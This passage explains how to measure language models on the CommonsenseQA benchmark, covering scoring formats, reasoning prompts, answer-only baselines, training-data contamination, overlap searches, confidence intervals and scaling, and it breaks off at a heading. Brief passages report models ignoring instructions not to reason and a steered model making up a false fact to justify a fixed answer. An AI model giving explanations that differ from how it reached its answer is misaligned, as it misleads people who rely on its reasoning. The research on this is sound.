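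Taking the most probable of the five letters as the model's answer can give a different result from letting the model write its answer. If the model is about to write "The bishop is a clergyman, so the answer is C", the most probable first token is "The", and all five letters have tiny probabilities. The most probable letter among them may not be C. Instruction tuning also uses conversations with special markers around each message, so a plain prompt without these markers tests the model in an unfamiliar setting.

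Finding the letter is harder than it sounds. These are some replies a chat model might give to the bishop question:

| Reply | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "C" | Nothing |
| "A bishop would go by car, so C." | A program that takes the first capital letter from A to E reads this as option A |
| "In a car." | There is no letter, though the answer is right |
| "It could be C, but a chess bishop moves diagonally, so none of these is certain." | The model has mentioned a letter without choosing it |

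A program that looks for a fixed phrase, such as "Answer: C" on the last line, avoids most of these problems if the prompt asks for that phrase. A second pass can compare replies that lack a letter with the text of the options. Testers sometimes use another language model to read the replies, which handles odd phrasing better but makes its own mistakes. Hua and colleagues blamed grading errors for much of the apparent sensitivity of models to prompt wording, so it is worth reading a sample of the replies by hand, especially those the program marked wrong.

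The tester also has to decide how to score replies with no readable answer. Suppose 5% of the replies are unreadable and the model is right on 85% of the others. The score is 80.75% if unreadable replies count as wrong and 85% if the tester leaves them out. Counting them as wrong is safer, because leaving them out rewards a model for avoiding hard questions. The tester should still report the share of unreadable replies next to the score.

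Gu and colleagues left rules for extracting answers from a model's written response to future work, so their standard does not settle these choices. They alone can make two published scores for the same chat model differ. Asking for only a letter tests something different from letting the model reason first, so the write-up should also include the instruction.

### Choosing a format

Researchers following a model during training should use the cloze format from the start, with the same five solved examples each time. Qian and colleagues got the clearest signal from the average probability of the right answer, corrected for its length in characters. Accuracy changes only when the right answer overtakes the others, so it misses gradual progress. But the average probability can also rise because the model is learning the style of the answers, so researchers should plot accuracy too. They should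 also run the letter format and plot it as a separate line, because accuracy in that format will probably stay near 20% for a while and then rise quickly, and the jump mostly shows the model learning the format.

To compare finished base models, follow the OLMES rule of Gu and colleagues:

1. Write one prompt for each format, with the same five hand-picked examples. Spread their right answers over the letters.
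2. Run every model on all 1,221 development questions in both formats. OLMES uses the PMI score for the cloze format on CommonsenseQA.
3. For each model, keep the higher of the two scores.

The rule gives weak models credit for knowledge that they can't express in letters, and it lets strong models compare the options. However, taking the better of two noisy scores raises the result slightly, by less than a point when the two are about equal. The rule can also lead to comparing one model's cloze score with another's letter score. For example, Falcon-7B's 73.4% is a cloze score and Llama 3 8B's 73.9% is a letter score, so the two shouldn't be read as a tie. With letters alone, Falcon-7B gets 20.2%. It is therefore best to report both scores for every model and say which one the rule picked. If the lead is only a few points and both models use letters, it is best to run the five cyclic orders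 before calling one of them better.

A chat model should get each question in the letter format, with the markers it was trained on, and be scored on the reply it writes. The prompt should ask for the final answer in a fixed form. The options can be shuffled with a recorded random seed, or the test can run all five cyclic orders and take a majority vote. Unreadable replies should count as wrong, and their number should be reported. A cloze score can still be useful for comparing the chat model with its base version, but it is a poor measure of how well the model answers users.

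## Letting the model write facts or reasoning first

All the formats so far score an option or a letter directly after the question. One CommonsenseQA question asks "Where does a heifer's master live?", and its options include "farm house" and "slaughter house". T5-11B, a Google model with 11 billion weights, puts 89% of its probability on "slaughter house" and 1% on "farm house". It may well have learned that a heifer is a young cow and that cows belong to farmers, but these formats score the options before it can write this down. Researchers have tried adding text that a model writes first, such as answers to its own questions, a few facts or a chain of reasoning.

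### Self-talk

Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, had a language model write clarifying questions and then answer them. On the heifer question the procedure would go like this, with invented wording for the model's part:

1. The tester adds a fixed opening such as "What is the definition of", and the model completes it with "a heifer?" The tester collects five completions for each opening.
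2. The tester adds the matching opening "The definition of a heifer is", and the model completes it with "a young cow that has not had a calf". The tester collects ten of these clarifications for each clarifying question.
3. The tester joins the question, one option and one clarification into a single text and takes the average log-probability of its tokens. Each option keeps its best score over all the clarifications, and the option with the highest score wins.

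Self-talk helped on four of six question sets but lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA. The best model without clarifications, GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion weights), got 37.2% on the development set. The best combination with self-talk, which used GPT-2 Medium to write the clarifications and GPT-2 Large to score the options, got 32.4%. On the hidden test set, accuracy fell from 34.0% to 26.9%. Every language model that Shwartz and colleagues used to write clarifications lowered average accuracy by three to four points.

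The scoring rule may be part of the problem, because its average includes the clarification's own words and so favors clarifications that are easy to predict, whether or not they help with the question. The dataset may be another part. Clarifications taken straight from ConceptNet also lowered accuracy, by 3.2 points, although the questions come from ConceptNet. Most of the distractors come from ConceptNet too, so a true fact is available to support each of those.

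Shwartz and colleagues also asked people to rate clarifications that turned a wrong choice into a right one. Across the question sets, the raters considered only about 40% of them helpful. Some of the gains on the other question sets therefore probably came from related words in the added text rather than the information in it.

### Generated knowledge prompting

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, dropped the fixed openings. They wrote five examples of a question followed by a useful fact, and GPT-3 continued the pattern with up to 20 facts for each new question. The examples taught it to give a fact that leads to the answer without stating the answer. A second model, T5-11B, then scored the options once with the question alone and once after each fact. In symbols, with *k*₀ standing for no fact and *k*₁ to *k*₂₀ for the facts:

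score(*a*) = the largest of P(*a* | *k*ₘ, *q*) for *m* = 0 to 20

Here P is the option's probability divided by the total probability of the five options. The predicted answer is the option with the highest score, so a single fact determines each prediction.

For the heifer question, GPT-3 wrote "The master of a heifer is a farmer." Given this sentence, T5-11B scored "farm house" at 0.92. This narrowly beat "slaughter house", whose score of 0.89 from the question alone still counted.

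The method raised T5-11B's accuracy on the development set from 39.9% to 47.3%. Liu and colleagues also tried other kinds of text from GPT-3:

| What GPT-3 wrote for T5-11B to read first | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.9% |
| Random sentences | 21.8% |
| Continuations of the question | 42.5% |
| Self-talk clarifications | 45.4% |
| Facts | 47.3% |
| Proposed answers | 51.8% |

Self-talk gained 5.5 points here, so the method can work despite its failure in 2020. GPT-3 writes better clarifications than GPT-2, and Liu and colleagues scored only the option's words instead of the whole text.

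With 20 random sentences, T5-11B's accuracy fell almost to the 20% expected from guessing. Choosing the best-supported answer is risky because there is a good chance that one of the irrelevant sentences makes the model confident in a wrong option.

The last row casts doubt on the idea that the model lacks facts. T5-11B did better when GPT-3 proposed answers than when it wrote facts, and GPT-3 got 71.6% when it answered the questions itself after a few examples. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from GPT-3's knowledge passing to a weaker model. Both models contributed to the 47.3% score, so a tester who uses this method should name both.

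The gain also nearly disappeared when the scoring model was strong. Generated facts raised the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a version of T5-11B fine-tuned to answer questions, from 85.2% to 85.3%, or two more correct answers. Adding random sentences instead produced three more correct answers.

### Reasoning step by step

In step-by-step reasoning, also called chain-of-thought prompting, a single model writes out its reasoning before answering. The tester adds an instruction such as "Let's think step by step", and the model might write "A heifer is a young cow. Farmers own cows, and a farmer lives in a farm house."

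Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, compared reasoning before answering with answering immediately, using 14 instruction-tuned models and 20 question sets. The table shows results for five of the models, with no solved examples in the prompt. GSM8K is a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

| Model | CommonsenseQA, immediate | CommonsenseQA, after reasoning | GSM8K, immediate | GSM8K, after reasoning |
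|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9% | 68.5% | 18.5% | 85.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 84.4% | 83.5% | 37.0% | 85.6% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 87.3% | 87.4% | 40.1% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.3% | 85.1% | 62.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4o | 87.3% | 86.5% | 58.8% | 95.8% |
| Average of all 14 models | 79.2% | 77.9% | 32.1% | 84.4% |

Reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 52 points on GSM8K but lowered it by about one point on CommonsenseQA, where nine models did worse, four did better and one stayed the same. Adding seven solved examples to the prompt made little difference. With those examples, ten models averaged 74.1% without reasoning and 74.8% with it, and nearly all of that gain came from Qwen 2 7B.

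Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in 110 published papers. Reasoning helped by an average of 12 points in mathematics and 14 in other tasks with symbols, but by less than one point outside mathematics, symbols and logic. They argue that because each step can use the written result of the one before, reasoning mostly helps a model with calculations, which the heifer question doesn't require.

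The loss for Llama 3.1 8B is uncertain. In a later study, the same model scored 75.7% on the development set with step-by-step reasoning. That is seven points more than Sprague and colleagues measured with reasoning, and about the same as they measured with immediate answers. The later study used a stronger language model to find the answers in the replies, and probably a different prompt. Reasoning seems to make little difference on CommonsenseQA, and a gain or loss of a few points for a single model may come from the setup.

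### Whether newer models gain more

The newer comparisons mostly use question sets other than CommonsenseQA, and they also cast doubt on how people measure the gain from reasoning. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that many models reason even when the prompt forbids it. They told 29 models to give only the final answer, and the models still answered at length about a third of the time. The researchers then forced short answers by writing the opening words and stopping the model after 16 tokens. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the gain from reasoning for Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, was 2.7 points when measured against the requested short answers and 16.0 points when measured against the forced ones.

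Hidden reasoning of this kind could make the gain on CommonsenseQA look smaller than it is, but it probably doesn't explain Sprague and colleagues' result. They checked that the answer came early in the replies, and the 32% on GSM8K shows that the models mostly weren't working the problems out first.

Ariel and colleagues did not test CommonsenseQA. The closest question set they used was HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages. The median gain from reasoning there was 0.7 points. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tested five small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On a set of social questions, the models averaged 85.8% without reasoning and 85.6% with it. On logic puzzles, their average rose from 68.6% to 78.2% with reasoning.

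Results on *BrainBench* (2026), a set of commonsense questions with hidden catches, are more mixed. Thinking mode raised accuracy on questions about what people mean in social situations by 26.7 points for GPT-5.4 and 33.3 for Claude Opus 4.6, but it lowered accuracy on several other kinds of question. All the published gains are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that each category has few questions, so the individual figures are rough.

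Reasoning can even help with plain recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) compares models with thinking on and off on SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts. With thinking on, GPT-5 rose from 20.1% to 41.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 rose only from 23.0% to 25.9%. Some current models may also gain on CommonsenseQA, but the gain can't be large for models that already score close to 90% on a test whose answer key contains errors.

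For some models, nobody can measure the gain from reasoning by comparing scores with and without it. Ariel and colleagues note that the current flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A CommonsenseQA score for such a model always includes reasoning, so it isn't directly comparable with a base model's score from the letter format.

### Counting the facts in a question

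Written reasoning mostly doesn't help on CommonsenseQA, which suggests that the questions test recall, or inferences short enough for a model to make without writing them down. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Surface Simplicity* that many of the questions do need inference. Their example is "Where do all animals live?", with the options "the moon", "fairgrounds", "surface of earth", "meadow" and "zoos". A person reaches the answer, "surface of earth", by noticing that each of the other places leaves out some animals.

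Their method, ReComSBench, ranks questions by the number of facts in a model's reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B writes several chains of reasoning for each question, and the researchers keep only those that end in the dataset's correct answer. A language model then splits each remaining chain into facts, in the three-part form of ConceptNet's triples. The method treats the chain with the fewest facts as the best one, and the question's difficulty is the number of facts in that chain that the question doesn't already contain.

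Lian and colleagues sorted the questions by this number and compared the easiest third with the hardest. Llama 3.1 8B, answering without written reasoning, scored 84.1% on the easiest and 59.3% on the hardest. Gemma 2 9B, which they did not use to rank the questions, scored 87.3% and 67.7%.

They conclude that ordinary scores reflect both knowledge and reasoning, and they try to separate the two by putting the facts from the best chain into the prompt. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 73.2% to 83.8% and shrank the gap between the easy and hard thirds from 24.8 points to 6.9. They attribute the remaining errors to a lack of knowledge and treat the improvement as a measure of how much the need for reasoning had lowered accuracy.

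The ranking can't support this, for several reasons. One is that the method takes the shortest correct chain, and the model produces fewer correct chains for questions it often gets wrong. Suppose that every correct chain, whatever the question, is equally likely to have 8, 10, 12, 14 or 16 facts. A question that the model gets right in all five attempts would have a shortest chain of 8.8 facts on average, while one that it gets right only once would average 12. The second question would rank as needing more inference, so the ranking would show a gap in accuracy even if all the questions needed the same amount.

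The number of facts also depends on how much the model writes. The questions in the study typically have between 8 and 16 facts, but the heifer question seems to need only two or three. A model that is unsure may discuss every option at length, adding facts the question doesn't need. Because a chain has to end in the dataset's answer, a question whose listed answer is wrong requires strained reasoning and is probably in the hard third.

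Putting the facts in the prompt doesn't fix this, because they come from chains that the researchers chose for reaching the right answer. One of the facts for the animal question is that the surface of the earth "satisfies universal habitat conditions", which nearly gives the answer away. If the facts hint at the answer, accuracy will rise whether the model lacked knowledge, reasoning or neither. Even without the hint, the simplest explanation for a gain from added facts is that the model lacked them, but Lian and colleagues take the gain to show the opposite.

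Lian and colleagues repeated the experiment with facts from Gemma 2 and found the same trends, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model. But the same questions are probably hard for both models, so the problem with the shortest chain remains. Lian and colleagues acknowledge that the method still depends on the model that writes the facts, and that those facts may not be the ones a question requires.

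A better test would use the same number of correct chains for every question and have people or an unrelated model write the facts without seeing the answer key. Until someone runs such a test, the 24.8-point gap mainly shows that Llama 3.1 8B does worse on questions where it struggles to produce a short correct explanation.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

Reading the reasoning itself is a more direct approach. In *ReTraceQA* (2025), published at the ACL conference in July 2026, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues collected step-by-step answers from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion weights. This is the study in which Llama 3.1 8B got 75.7%. Three of the researchers read the answers, marked the first faulty step in each and classified the faults as false facts, bad inferences or misreadings of the question. They set aside 238 CommonsenseQA questions, about a fifth of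 those they looked at, as ambiguous, garbled or marked with the wrong answer.

Of the remaining 899 replies to CommonsenseQA questions, 603 had the right answer. About 147 replies had the right answer but a fault in the reasoning, which is 16.3% of all 899 replies and roughly 24% of the right answers.

The average hides a large difference between models. Molfese and colleagues also had OpenAI's o1-mini judge a new set of replies from each model:

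| Model | Right answer | Right answer and sound reasoning | Share of right answers with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.6% | 27.7% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 67.1% | 45.9% | 32% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.1% | 58.7% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 74.2% | 60.8% | 18% |
| Phi-4-mini | 65.8% | 57.1% | 13% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 78.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.7% | 72.8% | 4% |

The smallest models often reach the right option through faulty reasoning, and the largest two seldom do. The judge agreed with the human readers on only 82% of the CommonsenseQA replies, so differences of a few points mean little. But the drop from 42% to 4% is much too large to come from the judge's mistakes alone.

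Small models fail at both recall and inference, with false facts somewhat more common than bad inferences. Among all the faulty CommonsenseQA replies, including those with wrong answers, the first fault was a false fact in 41.9%, a bad inference in 34.0% and a misreading in 24.1%. In one example of bad inference, the question asks why a hunter in winter could hear every motion in the woods, and a model wrote that "being still" would make it harder to hear movements. The model had its facts mostly right but drew the wrong conclusion from them.

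A right answer that follows a faulty step isn't always luck. Models often go through the options of a multiple-choice question one by one, and a false remark about "slaughter house" does no harm if the model rejects that option anyway. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) traces which steps a final answer depends on, and in the models studied, most errors were not among those steps. For some models, these unused errors were much more common on a multiple-choice science test than on a mathematics contest that asks for a number, probably because a short list of options leaves more ways to reach the right answer after a mistake.

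The written reasoning may also differ from how the model reached its answer. In one experiment in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, the researchers shifted a model's internal activations toward the answer "yes" while it reasoned about a sports question. The model, which had been answering correctly, then wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and changed its answer to match. The answer came first and the model made up a fact to support it, so a false statement in a reply doesn't prove that the model lacks the knowledge.

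## Checking that the score comes from knowledge

A model can score well on CommonsenseQA without knowing much about everyday life. It might be able to pick the right options without seeing the question, or it might have trained on the questions. A small lead over another model can also be luck. Checking for these problems takes little computing time, and anyone who has already computed the PMI score can get the answer-only baseline without running the model again.

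### Scoring the options without the question

The answer-only baseline is the accuracy a model reaches when it scores the options without seeing the question. In the cloze format, the tester compares the options' log-probabilities after the neutral prompt. If the right options are no more probable on their own than the distractors, accuracy should be close to the 20% expected from guessing.

Holtzman and colleagues ran this baseline on the development set with four sizes of GPT-3:

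| GPT-3 size (weights) | Options only | With the question (raw score) |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 billion | 15.9% | 33.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 17.4% | 40.0% |
| 13 billion | 16.4% | 48.8% |
| 175 billion | 16.3% | 61.0% |

The baseline stays at 16 to 17% while the score with the question nearly doubles, so GPT-3's accuracy can't come from the options alone.

The baseline is also too far below 20% to be bad luck. The standard error at 20% is about 1.1 points, so 16.3% is more than three standard errors too low. This may be because workers wrote the questions in sets of three that share three answer concepts, with each concept the correct answer to one question in the set. Without the question, a model always ranks these concepts in the same order, so the one it ranks highest is correct about a third of the time.

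A model with no preference would pick one of the two distractors added by the worker 40% of the time and be right in a third of the remaining cases, for an accuracy of 20%. GPT-3's accuracy of 16.3% implies that it picked an added distractor about 51% of the time. These distractors are probably more common phrases on average, perhaps because workers made up half of them and ConceptNet's entries are often odd. The raw score is therefore at a slight disadvantage on this dataset, since the more common phrase is slightly more likely to be wrong.

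By the same arithmetic, the baseline can't go much above 33% when the model scores each option separately. The letter format has no such limit, because a model that has memorized a question could recognize its list of five options and pick the answer, so it is worth running the baseline with letters too. A result well above 33% would suggest that the model has trained on the questions.

Even when the baseline is low, the model may answer correctly without understanding the question. It may only associate "fox" with "hen house", though the related distractors limit how much this helps.

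### Benchmarks that models can answer without the question

Some other commonsense benchmarks do much worse on this check. GPT-3 with 175 billion weights got 43.5% on HellaSwag from the endings alone, where guessing gets 25%. Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, ran this answer-only baseline on four benchmarks with Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion weights, and five smaller models of the same kind. Gopher's developers had removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test sets, so memorized questions probably don't explain the results.

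| Benchmark | Guessing | Gopher, options only | Gopher, with the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 25% | 57.0% | 79.1% |
| PIQA | 50% | 73.2% | 80.5% |
| Social IQa | 33.3% | 36.3% | 50.2% |
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.8% | 71.1% |

Gopher's 80.5% on PIQA is less impressive given that it scores 73.2% without the question, which describes the practical task. Between the smallest model, with 44 million weights, and Gopher, accuracy on PIQA rose by 17.9 points with the question and by 13.0 points without it, so nearly three quarters of the apparent progress did not depend on the question.

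Hoffmann and colleagues recommend judging a model by the difference between the two scores. This is sensible, but it can be too strict. If a wrong solution in PIQA is physically absurd whatever the task, a model that rejects it is using common sense, but subtracting the baseline removes this from the result. A high baseline also leaves less room for improvement. Seeing the question could raise Gopher's score by at most 26.8 points on PIQA, compared with 63.7 on Social IQa.

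On HellaSwag, much of the baseline seems to come from bad writing. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to look for faults in all 10,042 validation questions and checked a sample of its judgments against people's. Gemini flagged utterly implausible wording in the distractors of 85.1% of the questions, including a car seat made of "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl". It flagged grammar mistakes or typos in the distractors of 68.6% of the questions and in 24.1% of the right answers. Part of that gap exists because each question has three distractors and one right answer. If every option had a 24.1% chance of a mistake, about 56% of questions would have at least one faulty distractor.

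Chizhov and colleagues then removed the question text and ran ten models again. On average, 68% of the predictions stayed the same. For Qwen 2.5 32B, scored by log-probability, the results were:

| Result on HellaSwag | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Right with and without the question | 60% |
| Same wrong answer both times | 12% |
| Right only with the question | 24% |
| Right only without the question | 2% |
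| Two different wrong answers | 3% |

All ten models answered the same 18% of questions correctly without the text. Chizhov and colleagues doubt that memorization is the main cause, partly because the models also repeated many of their wrong answers, which memorizing the answer key would not produce. A model may use the question when it has it and still reach an answer it could have guessed from the options, so the 68% figure does not mean that models ignore the question in 68% of cases.

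A newer model, Google's Gemma 3 12B from 2025, does little better on PIQA, scoring 86.4% with the question and 77.1% without it. Of the benchmarks Chizhov and colleagues tested, only WinoGrande passed this check, because the model scored at chance once they removed the context.

### The case of OLMo-7B-0424

The answer-only baseline can fail to detect that a model trained on the questions, so the next step is to check the training data. In the tests by Gu and colleagues, OLMo-7B got 70.8% on CommonsenseQA. Its update two months later, OLMo-7B-0424, got 85.8%, more than Llama 3 70B, which is ten times its size and got 83.2%. On the other nine question sets, the update trailed Llama 3 70B by at least 3 points, and by as much as 25 on MMLU and 27 on ARC-Challenge.

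Both OLMo models come from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that publishes its training data. Ai2 announced the update as OLMo 1.7–7B, but it also goes by other names. According to the announcement, *OLMo 1.7–7B* (2024), the original model trained mostly on web pages, while the update also trained on new sources, including Flan. Flan is a Google collection of existing datasets rewritten as instructions with answers.

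The data card for the training text, Ai2's *Dolma* (2023), lists 52.1 million Flan documents with 16.5 billion tokens, about 1% of the mix. The second and final stage of training used 50 billion tokens, including all the available Flan data. If that means all 16.5 billion tokens, Flan made up about a third of that stage.

None of these documents mentions CommonsenseQA. Ai2's *Model Card for OLMo 7B April 2024* (2024) gives scores on 12 benchmarks, none of them CommonsenseQA. But Flan very probably contains the dataset, because *Abstraction-of-Thought Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2024) describes a collection built from Flan that includes "commonsenseqa". FLAN-T5, which Google trained on Flan, also learned from CommonsenseQA.

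OLMo-7B-0424 very likely trained on at least some CommonsenseQA questions, but Ai2's documents do not confirm it. According to the data card, Ai2 sampled Flan to balance its parts, so it may have reduced or dropped some datasets. It is also unclear whether the data included any development questions or only training questions. The data is public, so anyone can check both points by searching the Flan files for the questions.

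The scores fit this suspicion. In the cloze format, the updated model scored at most 71.6%, barely above the original model's 70.8%. Nearly all of the improvement came in the letter format, where the updated model scored 85.8% and an earlier OLMo of the same size scored about as well as guessing. If the updated model had learned much more about everyday life, its cloze score should have risen noticeably too. Other multiple-choice questions in Flan could have taught it to answer with letters, but that alone would hardly be enough to beat Llama 3 70B, which can also answer with letters.

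Training only on the training questions would not be cheating, since that is what they are for. But the 85.8% would then belong with fine-tuned results and would not be comparable to the score of a model that learned only from ordinary text.

### How developers search for overlap, and what they miss

The usual method searches the training text for n-grams, runs of *n* consecutive words, that also occur in a test question. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a search that uses runs of 8 to 13 words and ignores any run that occurs more than 10,000 times in the training text, since such runs are usually common phrases. Searching for shorter runs flags more unrelated text, but searching for longer ones misses short questions, which is a problem for CommonsenseQA because its questions are short. For example, "What do audiences clap for?" has only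 five words, so a search for runs of eight can't find it unless the searcher also includes the answer options.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the paper on a later Ai2 model, describes a tool for removing documents that contain benchmark text. The tool first samples n-grams from a document at regular intervals and checks whether any of them occurs in a benchmark. When one does, the tool counts how many neighboring n-grams on both sides also match, and removes the document if the count passes a threshold. The first version missed the reading benchmarks SQuAD v2, because of a processing mistake, and DROP, because its short questions refer to a long passage. The improved version checks questions, answers and passages separately. For multiple-choice tests, it compares the full text of the answers, not just the letters.

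This search found complete validation or test sets in the candidate training data, often with fixed phrases inserted between the parts of each question. Flan was one of the main sources. Ai2 focused the cleaning on the late stages of training because earlier research suggests that models memorize most strongly near the end. The large share of Flan in OLMo-7B-0424's last stage is therefore more worrying. For OLMo 2, the next generation, Ai2 had already removed every Flan document that shared at least 10% of its n-grams with a question in its test suite. The data card for OLMo-7B-0424's mix lists no such step.

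Finding an overlap does not prove that it raised the score. When the Olmo 3 developers trained the same model on cleaned and uncleaned data, some scores were substantially lower with the cleaned data, including DROP and SQuAD. Part of the decline may come from losing legitimate training data, since the cleaning also removed over 60,000 DROP training examples. On GSM8K, the model did better with the cleaned data, although the uncleaned data contained the entire benchmark. The developers of another model, Marin, had seen the same effect and attributed it to a mismatch in layout between the leaked questions and the test. Such a mismatch would also explain how training on CommonsenseQA could raise a letter score while barely changing a cloze score.

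Overlap in ordinary web pages may matter less. *DataComp-LM* (2024) removed MMLU and HellaSwag questions from its web text and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model, and the scores on the two tests did not fall. Its search flagged any page that contained a question's text and at least one of its options, which still produced many false matches for MMLU. When the training text contains a whole benchmark, it is safer to drop the benchmark. *Dolma* (2024), the paper on Ai2's training text, found entire datasets in that text, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, and left the affected ones out of its tests.

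A search for matching words also misses paraphrases, translations and text that developers chose because it resembles a test. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to pick web pages similar to the training questions of nine benchmarks, including CommonsenseQA, and added them to the pages that a general quality filter accepted. This step doesn't copy any test questions, so an overlap search wouldn't detect it. But a model trained on these pages has still seen text selected for the test, as Trinh and Le's model had.

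Many developers do not publish their training data, so outsiders can only test the model. Membership inference methods try to tell from a model's behavior whether a particular text was in its training data. Checking these methods is hard without a model whose training data is known, so *OLMo-Detect* (2026) built a benchmark for them on OLMo 2. A simpler test is to write new questions in the style of CommonsenseQA and see whether the model does much worse on them. With 200 new questions and a score of 70%, the margin of error is more than plus or minus six points, so a test of this size can reveal only large drops.

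### How much of a score is luck

Even a clean score is an estimate from a limited number of questions. The standard error of an accuracy *p* on *n* questions is √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*). For 70% on the 1,221 development questions, this is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,221), or 1.3 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 2.6 points, either way, from 67.4% to 72.6%. If testers repeated the test with many new sets of similar questions and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true accuracy. The same formula gives the six-point margin on the human score.

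Testers often compare two models by checking whether their confidence intervals overlap, which wastes information when both models answered the same questions, because some questions are easy or hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Suppose model A gets 855 of the 1,221 questions right (70.0%) and model B gets 885 (72.5%). The table uses invented counts to show two ways this could happen.

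| | Models that succeed on similar questions | Models that succeed on different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 780 | 700 |
| Only A right | 75 | 155 |
| Only B right | 105 | 185 |
| Both wrong | 261 | 181 |
| B's lead | 30 questions (2.5 points) | 30 questions (2.5 points) |
| 95% interval for the lead | 0.3 to 4.6 points | −0.5 to 5.4 points |

The standard error of the lead, counted in questions, is roughly the square root of the number of questions that only one model got right. In the middle column that number is 180, so the standard error is about 13.4 questions. The 95% interval is 30 ± 1.96 × 13.4, or about 4 to 56 questions. Dividing by 1,221 gives 0.3 to 4.6 percentage points.

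If the models were equally good, each of the 180 questions would be like a coin flip between A and B, and a split at least as uneven as 105 to 75 would happen only about 3% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. In the last column, a split at least as uneven as 185 to 155 would happen about 12% of the time, so B's lead could easily be luck. If the tester knew only the two totals and treated them as independent, the interval would run from −1.1 to 6.0 points.

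Published papers usually give only total scores, so a paired comparison isn't possible. OLMo-7B-0424 scored 2.6 points (32 questions) higher than Llama 3 70B, and treating the two scores as independent gives a confidence interval of −0.3 to 5.5 points for the difference. The smaller model may therefore not be better, but even a tie with a model ten times its size would need explaining.

These intervals account only for the chance selection of test questions, not for the effects of the solved examples, the prompt's wording or the scoring rule. Gu and colleagues think these choices usually matter more than extra questions, so they test only 1,000 questions from datasets with more than 1,500. They also note that the batch size and the type of graphics processor can change a model's choice when two options are almost tied. A tester can measure some of this variation by repeating the test with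 several sets of solved examples and reporting the range.

More questions would not fix faults that affect the whole dataset, such as errors in the answer key. Because ten people wrote most of CommonsenseQA, the confidence interval describes how a model would do on more questions from the same writers, not on everyday knowledge in general.

### What a reported score must state

Published scores can look comparable when they are not. Gu and colleagues compared two sources for ARC-Challenge that both used 25 solved examples. On a public leaderboard, Llama 2 13B got 59.4% and Llama 3 8B got 60.2%. In Meta's own results, the same models got 67.6% and 78.6%. The leaderboard had scored the answer texts and Meta had scored the letters. To let readers catch such differences, a CommonsenseQA result should state:

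- the exact name and version of the model, and whether it is a base model or has had instruction tuning
- the version of the dataset, the split and the number of questions
- the full text of the prompt, including the solved examples and the separators between them
- the format and the scoring rule, or, for written replies, how the tester found the answer and counted unreadable replies
- the answer-only baseline in the same format
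- whether anyone has searched the training data for CommonsenseQA, and by what method
- the 95% interval and, for a comparison of two models, how many questions only one of them got right

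## How accuracy changes with model size and training

Measuring the effect of size alone requires models that differ in little else, tested with the same prompt and scoring rule. Holtzman and colleagues came close to this by testing four sizes of GPT-2 and four of GPT-3 on the development set, in the cloze format without solved examples.

### GPT-2 and GPT-3

| Model | Weights | Raw score | PMI score |
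|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 25.5% | 36.4% |
| GPT-2 | 350 million | 30.9% | 41.8% |
| GPT-2 | 760 million | 33.3% | 44.5% |
| GPT-2 | 1.6 billion | 38.6% | 47.8% |
| GPT-3 | 2.7 billion | 33.2% | 44.7% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 40.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | 48.8% | 58.5% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 61.0% | 66.7% |

Accuracy rose with each increase in model size within both the GPT-2 and GPT-3 families. With the PMI score, GPT-2 gained 11.4 points as it grew about 13-fold (3.1 points per doubling), and GPT-3 gained 22 points as it grew 65-fold (3.7 per doubling). The answer-only baseline stayed at 16 or 17% for all eight sizes, so these gains depended on seeing the question. In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, by contrast, most of the improvement with size on PIQA appeared even without the question.

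The gain also depends on the scoring rule. Accuracy rose by 28 points from the smallest GPT-3 to the largest with the raw score, and by 22 with PMI. PMI's lead shrank from 11.5 points to 5.7, presumably because larger models are better at predicting oddly worded answers. If so, some of the gain with the raw score comes from handling unusual wording better.

The smallest GPT-3 scored 3.1 points lower than the largest GPT-2 with PMI and 5.4 points lower with the raw score, although it has about 1.7 times as many weights. OpenAI trained the two families on different text, and that may matter more than the modest difference in size.

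The largest GPT-3 got 72.0% with four solved examples and PMI. Llama 2 7B, a 2023 model that is 25 times smaller, got 74.2% with five examples and PMI.

### What doubling the size adds in later families

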